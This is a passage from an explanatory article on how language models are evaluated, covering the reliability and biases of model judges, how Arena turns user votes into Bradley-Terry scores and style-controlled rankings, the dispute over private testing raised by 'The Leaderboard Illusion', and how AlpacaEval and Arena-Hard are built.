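|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | RewardBench | 95.6% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | RewardBench | 94.0% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 8B | RewardBench | 82.9% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MT-Bench | 84.9% | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | MT-Bench | 83.6% | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 8B | MT-Bench | 81.0% | 0.62 | 0.41 |

They nearly match on RewardBench and fall about 0.2 short on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa is 34 points below its agreement. Chance accounts for about 15 of those points, and ties probably account for most of the rest.

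The reported kappas may be correct as measures of agreement with ties included. But they are low largely because judges and people disagree about which answers are equally good, so someone who only needs to know the winner in clear cases can trust the judges more than a kappa of 0.48 suggests. People agree with each other no better, since the same calculation on the human votes from 2023 gives about 0.45 for the first turn and 0.51 for the second. The best judges have reached that level, which helps explain why models of such different strength fall within a narrow band on MT-Bench.

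### JudgeBench and RewardBench

Judges' scores differ much more on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions in fields such as math and coding, labeled by which answer is correct rather than which one people prefer. *JudgeBench* (2024) reported that GPT-4o with an elaborate judging prompt chose correctly in only 56.6% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Using a different prompt, Norman and colleagues measured 66.7% for GPT-4o and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875.

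The order of the judges changed too. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Some of this movement is noise, because only tiny differences in score separate the ranks on MT-Bench. But the tests also measure different skills. A judge can predict well which reply people will like and still miss a confidently stated error about blood pressure drugs, so JudgeBench is more relevant to grading medical advice.

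RewardBench was made for reward models, which score answers while another model is being trained. The standard program for loading its 2,981 pairs always puts the better answer first, which causes two problems when people use the pairs to test judges. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%, and kappa would be zero for every judge, because when the correct choice is always the first answer, the observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers and got kappas from 0.616 to 0.898.

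### Asking again, and asking another judge

A judge may give different verdicts on the same pair of answers, even with the same prompt. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare two good answers to each of 29 tasks, and repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that task, and on one task 56% did. The order of the answers varied between trials, so position bias may have caused some of the differences. The comparisons were also hard by design, and the judges gave both sets of answers average scores above 9 out of 10. At a temperature of zero, the rate of differing verdicts fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

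Yagubyan calculates that a benchmark of 100 such questions would contain about 14 incorrect verdicts per run. This seems too harsh, because neither verdict is wrong if two answers are equally good, and random changes in both directions partly cancel out in a total. In his data, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which is too much to tell an 8 from a 9 with one score. If the errors are independent, the average of 160 such scores has a standard error of 0.6/√160, or about 0.05 points. Randomness in the judge is therefore a small problem for a model's overall MT-Bench score, though it is a serious one for a verdict on a single answer.

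Averaging doesn't remove differences between judges. Yagubyan's two judges chose the same winner on 22 of the 29 tasks, a kappa of 0.51, although they came from the same company. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the winner in 5 of 20 cases. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared six judges on whether AI agents had used software tools correctly. Even when given the correct tool calls, pairs of judges agreed 79.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.419. Kappa ranged from 0.225 to 0.606 across pairs, so the choice of judge can matter a great deal.

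### When the human graders disagree

Studies of language model judges usually combine several people's ratings into one label and treat it as correct. This can make a judge look better than people on the items that people find hardest. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined this in software engineering, where people had rated code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability.

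On the readability ratings, the model Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the median of nine human ratings, while the human raters had an alpha of 0.23 with each other. These figures are not directly comparable, because a median of nine ratings is much less noisy than one person's rating. He and colleagues therefore compared each person with the median of the other eight. Human agreement rose to 0.40, higher than the model's, although the difference was not statistically significant.

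Selecting disputed items also makes a model judge look better than the human raters, because the items were chosen for the raters' low agreement. On the code summaries that divided the raters most, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the pooled label, while the raters had an alpha of about zero with each other. When the researchers removed one rater from the panel and treated that person as the judge, that person had a similar lead over the remaining raters.

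Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the comparable human figure. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not do consistently better. The original MT-Bench comparison has a milder form of the first of these two problems, because it measured people against other single votes. These results show that a claim of "better than human agreement" needs a human figure obtained in the same way as the judge's, not that the judges are poor.

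### Do judges prefer their own answers?

A language model that favors its own answers when judging would push its developer's models up its rankings. In the 2023 data, GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher when Claude-v1 judged. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and Zheng and colleagues thought the data were too limited to establish whether models favor their own answers.

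Much of the later evidence for self-preference has a simpler explanation. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that is better than its rival in every case should choose itself in every case. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by having models grade selections instead of written answers, so that writing style could not affect the grade. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained. Labels alone brought self-preference back. Judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

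*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a very different result for written medical answers. It compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside models give that answer, which largely addresses the objection that a judge may prefer its own answer because it is better. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside models did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, and the judges favored answers from their developer's other models about as much as their own.

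A rubric doesn't eliminate a judge's preference for its own answers either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether familiar text explains this preference. Among the texts most predictable to a judge, the self-preference ratio (1 means no preference) was still 1.48 on programming problems but only 1.03 on health questions.

These findings are compatible if a judge responds to style and claims that match its own, even without identifying who wrote the answer. Medical answers contain a lot of both, unlike bare selections. A model that makes the false claim that ibuprofen is harmless with blood pressure tablets will also accept it when grading another model's answer, even if the names are hidden. The outside models could agree and still be wrong, so measuring the resulting grading errors would require grades from doctors.

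### Remedies

A simple remedy for position bias is to run each comparison twice with the answers swapped. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. This prevents position from deciding the winner, but a strongly biased judge produces many ties, some of which hide real differences. Randomizing the order instead balances the bias over many comparisons but leaves it in each verdict. Neither method corrects length bias, self-preference or missed factual errors, because these depend on the answers rather than their order.

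Reference answers help the judge catch errors of fact. On ten math questions, each graded twice with the answers in opposite orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6, but it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. Having it solve the problem in a separate conversation and then showing it that solution as a reference reduced the failures to 3. Because the judge wrote this reference itself, any mistake in it carries over into the grades. A reference known to be correct, as in Chandak and colleagues' tests, avoids this problem, but most open-ended requests have no such reference.

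Asking the same judge several times reduces random errors but doesn't correct a fixed bias, which recurs in every run. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested judges on whether summaries were faithful to their sources, and found that a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Turning off the randomness lowered accuracy by less than a point, which is hardly more than noise. In Yagubyan's tests, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs.

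A panel of different models should do better, since their errors may differ. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed this as an alternative to a single large judge. How much it helps depends on how independent the errors are. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges on a labeling task, which makes the panel worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to do so less than once. On those items, a unanimous verdict would have looked like strong evidence for the wrong answer, and only a comparison with human labels could reveal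 the mistake.

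## Arena and ranking models by users' votes

The research group that made MT-Bench opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. Unlike MT-Bench, the site has no fixed questions, and its visitors write the prompts and pick the better answers. It began as a university project, changed its name to LMArena in September 2024, became a company in April 2025 and changed its name to Arena in January 2026. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). The customers include AI companies whose models Arena ranks.

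### From a prompt to a vote

Suppose the woman with the ibuprofen question types it into Arena. Two unnamed models answer side by side. She votes for one answer or calls a tie, and the site then names the models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count, and neither do votes from a separate mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves.

Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats with a single model. It turns 10% of these chats into a comparison between two randomly chosen models. The prompts tend to be longer and harder than the usual ones, and they follow an earlier conversation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that people favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

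Several filters remove votes before the scoring:

- If a prompt is among the most frequently repeated ones, Arena keeps a limited number of copies. This removes about 10% of all votes.
- A language model looks for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, such as "What is your name?". Fewer than 4% of votes fall into this group.
- Since September 2025 Arena has dropped votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.
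- Requests for pictures don't count toward the text ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena had collected about 3 million votes by spring 2025. Arena now runs a dozen leaderboards, including ones for web development, images, video and AI agents, but its text leaderboard is the best known. In the first week of September 2026, the top model on the text leaderboard, Claude Fable 5, had 27,189 votes and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, had 72,099, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

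Much less is known about the voters. Arena describes them as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no proportions. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, with Russian alone reaching 15.7% in December 2024. They also think the users lean toward developers, who like to ask puzzles and math problems. In a released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. Arena's prompts come from real users, but these users chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots and may ask different things from someone who opens a chatbot to get a job done.

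### How votes become scores

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that takes the opponents into account. It gives every language model i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

If A is twice as strong as B, it should win two votes out of three. With β = ln θ, the same formula becomes

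P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

so only the difference between two models' β values matters. The program then looks for the set of β values that makes the actual votes as probable as possible. At that point, each model's expected number of wins against the opponents it met equals the number it really won.

With only two models, the answer can be worked out by hand. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, the best estimate of A's chance of winning is 64%. The ratio of the strengths is then 64/36, or 1.78, and the difference in β is ln 1.78, or about 0.575. Arena converts β into points with a formula borrowed from chess ratings:

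score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

One unit of β equals 173.7 points, so A leads by 0.575 × 173.7, or about 100 points. Arena adds the same constant to every model's score, which doesn't change the gaps. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected vote share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50.4% |
| 15 | 52.2% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
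| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

These shares hold only if every vote picks a winner. Arena has counted a tie as half a win for each side. If 30% of the votes between two models are ties, a model needs about 70% of the remaining votes for a 100-point lead, since 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.64.

The method can also compare models that were never paired with each other. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time. This only works if each model is equally strong on all prompts, which is often not the case. One model may be better at code and another at Russian, and the mix of prompts on Arena changes over the years. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task. When they shifted the mix from one task to the other and withdrew one model halfway through, the final ranking of all four changed. The simulation was built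 to show the problem, so it is little evidence of how large the problem is on Arena itself. But by spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models there had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to comparisons between models that rarely appear. The change keeps popular models from dominating the calculation, but it can't show how a retired model would have done on this year's prompts.

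### Confidence intervals and ranks

If a model's opponents are as strong as it is, the standard error of its score is about 347/√n points after n votes. Arena lists a model once its score has stabilized, after at least 1,000 votes. At 1,000 votes, the 95% confidence interval is about ±22 points. For Claude Fable 5, with 27,189 votes, the formula gives an interval of about ±4 points, and Arena reported ±5. For Claude Opus 4.6, it gives ±2.5, and Arena reported ±4. The reported intervals are wider partly because the reweighting makes the scores noisier.

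LMArena changed its ranking rule to take these intervals into account. Each model now gets a raw rank, which is its place in the order of scores, and a rank spread:

- Its best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.
- Its worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the company's open-source ranking program, includes scores from votes released in July 2025 that show how uncertain a model's rank can be. OpenAI's o3 was fourth with 1079 points and an interval from 1073 to 1086. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interval began at 1118, was clearly above it, so o3's best rank was 2. Among the top ten, eight other models, including Gemini, had intervals that reached above 1073, so its worst rank was 9.

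Under the earlier rule, the site showed only each model's best possible rank. This favored models with uncertain scores, because a new model with few votes and a wide interval could share a high rank with models whose high rank was better supported by votes.

In September 2026 the top three text models scored 1507, 1505 and 1504, and the top ten lay within 15 points. By the formula above, the first model should beat the third in 50.4% of decisive votes and the tenth in about 52%. Arena would need roughly 100,000 votes on each of two models to establish a three-point difference between them, and a difference that small would hardly matter to anyone choosing between them.

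### Style control

By 2024 some rankings looked odd. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, was ahead of much larger ones, and Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. One possible reason was that voters liked long answers with headings and bullet points. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tested this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry calculation:

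P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The four z values describe how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, z is the difference between the answers' token counts divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. The program estimates the γ values and the models' strengths together from the votes, so each style feature in effect gets its own score.

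If γ for length is 0.6, an answer twice as long as its rival gains 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.2, in log-odds. This is equal to 35 points and raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 55%. A model that always writes answers this long loses the bonus when Arena reports only its β. Under style control, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of decisive votes when both answers have the same length and formatting.

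Length mattered far more than the other three features. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The method can't fully separate style from substance, because the two often change together. One reply to the ibuprofen question may be longer because it includes the warning about kidneys. If voters prefer it, the calculation can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the length. When longer answers are also better on average, γ includes part of the effect of their quality, and models that write long, thorough answers score lower than they should. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomized trials that vary the style directly. Scores can also be too high, because flattery, a confident tone and emojis were not among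 the four features, and anything a model gained from them stayed in its score.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high Arena rank for it, but the rank came from a different model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. That model's answers could be very long. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labeled data, shows it answering "what time is it?" with bold text, emojis and a list of options.

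Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons and adding the version the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". It also promised to update its policies.

People did like the experimental model's answers, and their votes were genuine. The problem was that nobody could download the model they voted for. Its rank also gives a sense of how far a company can get by training for votes. In the July 2025 scores, which do not use style control, the experimental Maverick was still ninth, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

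### The Leaderboard Illusion

Three weeks later, Singh and colleagues published an audit of Arena covering 2 million comparisons. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that had complained about how rarely its models appeared on Arena. Arena also had a stake in the dispute, because it earns money from several of the companies that the audit describes as favored.

The audit found that companies could test many unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the best. From January to March 2025, the team collected comparisons from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. By this count, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that Meta then published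 a version that came second.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical, because the winner is usually the one with the luckiest votes. Singh and colleagues estimate the gain as

gain ≈ σ × √(2 ln N)

where N is the number of versions and σ is the standard deviation of their measured scores. With 3,000 votes per version, luck alone produces a σ of 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would come out 17.7 points too high. The formula overshoots a little. For 50 draws from a normal distribution, the exact figure is 2.25σ, or about 14 points.

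Real versions also differ in quality, which increases the standard deviation, σ, and therefore the gain. The size of this effect is the most disputed number in the audit. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary of their findings, but at about 50 points for 20 versions in their main text and appendix. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require a σ of about 65 points, so two versions would differ by 73 points on average. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require a σ of about 27 points, and the average difference would be 30.

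The team also ran a small test on the real site, submitting two different versions of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. The 38-point difference fits the smaller estimate better, but this is a single pair and the two confidence intervals overlapped. Two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1069 and 1052, with four models in between. That difference is well within the margin of error, so luck can move a model several places where scores are close.

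### Unequal access to data

A company whose model answers prompts on Arena can keep those prompts and learn from them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. The big companies had more models on the site, and the site showed their models more often. On one day in early 2025, a single Google model took part in 34% of the comparisons the team collected, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. The team had only 100 to 200 comparisons for a typical day, so the daily rates are rough.

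The prompts are useful because some of them recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January 2025. To see what a company could gain, the team trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On Arena-Hard, an automatic test built from Arena prompts, their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not improve their academic knowledge.

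This is good evidence that training on Arena's prompts helps a model answer similar prompts. It is weaker evidence that the training doesn't help elsewhere, because MMLU's multiple-choice questions test only a small part of what people want from a chatbot. Someone who wants help with an email might also prefer the model trained on Arena data.

### Arena's reply and its current rules

LMArena disputed most of these points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models, including vision models, for Cohere itself in 2025. Singh and colleagues counter that only some companies seem to have known they could test models privately, since they found no private versions from academic labs.

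The company also objected to the audit's figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The audit's figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding its share for open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to the company's figure.

In LMArena's simulation with real votes, private testing produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena pointed out that this bias fades as new votes arrive. An 11-point bias shrinks to little more than one point if 24,000 new votes are added to the original 3,000. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defense, adds that the audit mixed this kind of luck with real differences between versions, and argues that the purpose of a benchmark is to find the best version.

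Arena is right about luck, at least for models that stay on the site long enough. Its argument about real differences is less convincing, because picking the version that voters like best improves the product only as far as votes reflect quality, and the experimental Maverick shows that they don't always do so. A company that tests 27 versions can also learn much more precisely what voters like than one that tests a single version. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public reply didn't address this incentive. He also pointed out that the public could have learned something from the hidden scores about how well the companies were doing.

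Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as revised on April 30, 2026, takes up some of the audit's recommendations.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | What Arena does under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Gives the scores of unreleased models only to the company that made them |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Allows several versions, "subject to our system's constraints", with no published number |
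| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | Has no such rule |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty | Usually gives public models equal chances, but may show new and leading ones more often |
| List every retired model | Keeps a public list |

The policy addresses the Maverick problem more directly. If a company wants a score on the leaderboard before the public release, it has to confirm in writing that the tested and public models are identical, and release the model within two weeks of the score. If the models differ, Arena removes the model. Scores that include votes from anonymous testing are also labeled "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. These rules address lucky scores and the substitution of one model for another, but companies can still test many versions, learn from the conversations and withhold the weaker scores.

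The April policy also lets the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The score therefore applies to the model with those instructions, and a customer who uses different ones may get answers in a different style. This permission does not appear in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy that also covers agents and limits the leaderboard to models available worldwide.

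### Two votes out of 57,477

Near the top of the leaderboard, just a few votes can decide the order. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would put another model in first place. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores to confirm the change.

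Removing just two votes (0.003%) from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another, GPT-4-1106-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect. If GPT-4 has a 95% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model and loses, the result is 0.95 wins below expectation, compared with 0.5 for a loss in an even contest.

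Other data sets needed larger changes:

| Votes or results | Number removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-Bench may be more stable than Arena simply because its top two models were further apart. It compared only six models, and GPT-4 was well ahead of the next one, while the top two models in the Arena data were versions of the same model with almost the same score. Huang and colleagues found that the smaller the gap between two models, the fewer votes it takes to reverse their order. They suggest instead that MT-Bench is more stable because of its expert graders and carefully written questions.

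The two votes were also the ones whose removal would affect the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, and nobody had a reason to remove these two. The result shows that when two models are nearly tied, first place is almost no evidence that one is better, as the confidence intervals should already suggest. It doesn't show that Arena's scores are unreliable in general, since a 100-point lead would survive the loss of many votes. The top three models in the text ranking scored 1507, 1505 and 1504 in September 2026, so about the most the ranking supports is that each is among the best ten or so.

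Close scores also make a leaderboard more tempting to manipulate. Several research groups have shown that a modest number of dishonest votes could move a model up the ranking. Arena uses bot detection, voting limits and its filter for unusual voters to make this harder.

### What a vote measures

A user's vote on a factual answer is only as reliable as their knowledge or willingness to check it, but when they ask for a birthday poem, their preference may be the only measure of quality.

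Surge AI gives examples of voters choosing false answers. In one, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. The losing answer correctly said that the sizes differ. In another example, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

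Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It didn't explain how it chose the votes or who re-examined them, and because it sells expert ratings, it benefits from the idea that amateur ones are worthless. The meaning of the figure also depends on how ties were counted. If every vote had a winner, random voting would produce about 50% disagreement, so 52% would mean that voters have no ability to recognize a better answer. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study in which GPT-4 agreed with 87% of Arena's decisive votes. If ties count as disagreement, 52% is less surprising, since even the graduate students who graded MT-Bench disagreed with each other 37% of the time when ties were included. The models in Surge AI's sample may also have been closer in quality than those of 2023. The examples show that voters sometimes reward errors, but the 52% figure is not a usable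 estimate of how often they do.

Arena has tried to get closer to expert judgment by sorting the prompts. Since November 2025 it has had separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and healthcare, and one for "expert" prompts, the 5.5% that require the deepest and most specific reasoning. Arena reports that the expert prompts separate the models more sharply. People who can write such a prompt are probably also better at judging the answers. But Arena doesn't sort the voters by expertise. The woman who asked the ibuprofen question would be voting in the medical ranking, and she might well prefer a friendly, reassuring reply to one that warned her about her kidneys.

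Anything trained on the votes has the same limit. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEvals, which, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, rank models using reward models based on millions of user preferences. The reward models can predict what voters would like without new votes, but they provide no independent evidence of whether the voters were right.

Arena no longer relies on votes alone to rank agents, which carry out longer tasks. The agent leaderboard it opened in June 2026 also tracks user actions such as downloading the finished file, asking for another attempt or complaining. A download doesn't prove that the file was correct, but unlike most votes between two anonymous answers, the decision to download has some consequence for the user.

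## Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and WildBench as substitutes for human votes

A company training a chatbot may want to compare dozens of versions before releasing one, but it can't collect thousands of votes on each. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, which date from 2023 and 2024, are designed to reproduce Arena's ranking without voters. Each sends a model a fixed set of open-ended requests, and a judge model grades the answers. In 2024 one run cost about $5 to $20.

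The papers on Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and WildBench all defend their benchmarks by citing a high correlation with Arena. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) call Arena a "silver standard". They use it because it is the largest public source of human judgments, but concede that its voters may care more about surface features than about facts.

### AlpacaEval's win rate and length correction

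AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the online demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. The tested model answers each one, and GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, compares the answer with a baseline answer also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, which is 50% for the baseline against itself.

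AlpacaEval's developers didn't correct for length at first, because the people in their data also preferred longer answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, they found that a model could score much higher just by being wordy. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible and compared those answers with its ordinary ones. The detailed answers won 64.3% of the time, while answers it gave when told to be concise won 22.9%.

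Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three things: the models, the length of the answers and the instruction.

P(model wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ]

- θₘ and θ_b are the general strengths of the tested model and the baseline.
- d is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict.
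- γ describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ values describe how much that matters for each model.

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns the sum into a probability. The tanh function flattens for large values, so an answer that is already very long gains little from becoming longer. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

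Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with θₘ − θ_b = −0.2, but its answers are always one standard deviation longer. If φ is 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61. Ignoring the instruction term, the model wins with probability logistic(−0.2 + 0.61), or 60%. Without the length term, the probability falls to logistic(−0.2), or 45%.

On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The regression also created a loophole. Someone could cut a model's answers to a few characters except where they were clearly better than the baseline's, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. Doing this raised one win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values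 of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the original rate.

The Spearman correlation with Arena, which is based on the gap between each model's two ranks, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The difference has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. Arena did not yet correct its ranking for style, so a real difference would suggest that the judge favored longer answers more than the voters did.

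Longer answers still tend to get higher grades. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) used newer judges on prompts from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval and found correlations of 0.21 to 0.25 between an answer's length and its grade. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since longer answers can be better, but these figures fit poorly with the near-zero correlations that Norman and colleagues reported.

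### How Arena-Hard selects its prompts

Many of AlpacaEval's instructions are too easy to separate good models. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, give the example "What is the capital of Australia?" and count more than 20 requests for recipes. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, wanted harder prompts without paying experts to write them, so they built a program to pick them out of Arena's own traffic. It works in five steps:

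1. Start with 200,000 Arena prompts and remove duplicates, conversations with several turns and anything not in English.
2. Convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group similar prompts into about 4,000 topics.
3. Have GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The prompt gets one point for each.
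4. Discard prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five. More than 500 topics remain.
5. Choose 250 of these topics at random and take two prompts from each.

The resulting benchmark has 500 prompts, and selecting them cost about $500. High-scoring topics include game development and mathematical proofs, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. GPT-4 Turbo's labels for what makes a prompt demanding matched the majority view of three other models 85.6% of the time, but no people took part in the check.

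The ibuprofen question would probably fall short of the six points needed to enter Arena-Hard. It is specific, practical and requires accurate medical knowledge, but it isn't creative or complex. Lin and colleagues found that coding and debugging make up more than 57% of Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favor technical subjects.

### Separability and agreement

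In the first version of Arena-Hard, the judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. The judge writes its own solution first and then rates its preference on a five-point scale. It compares each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. A Bradley-Terry calculation turns these into a win rate against GPT-4-0314.

Li and colleagues argue that a correlation is not enough to show that a benchmark works, because it ignores how uncertain the scores are. They propose three other measures:

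- Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.
- Agreement with confidence compares the benchmark with Arena pair by pair. A pair counts +1 if both separate the two models in the same order, −1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either can't separate them. The score is the average.
- The pair rank Brier score takes the probability that the benchmark gives to one model ranking above another. It rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalizes confidence in wrong ones, and a lower score is better.

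They calculated all three for 20 models, which make 190 pairs.

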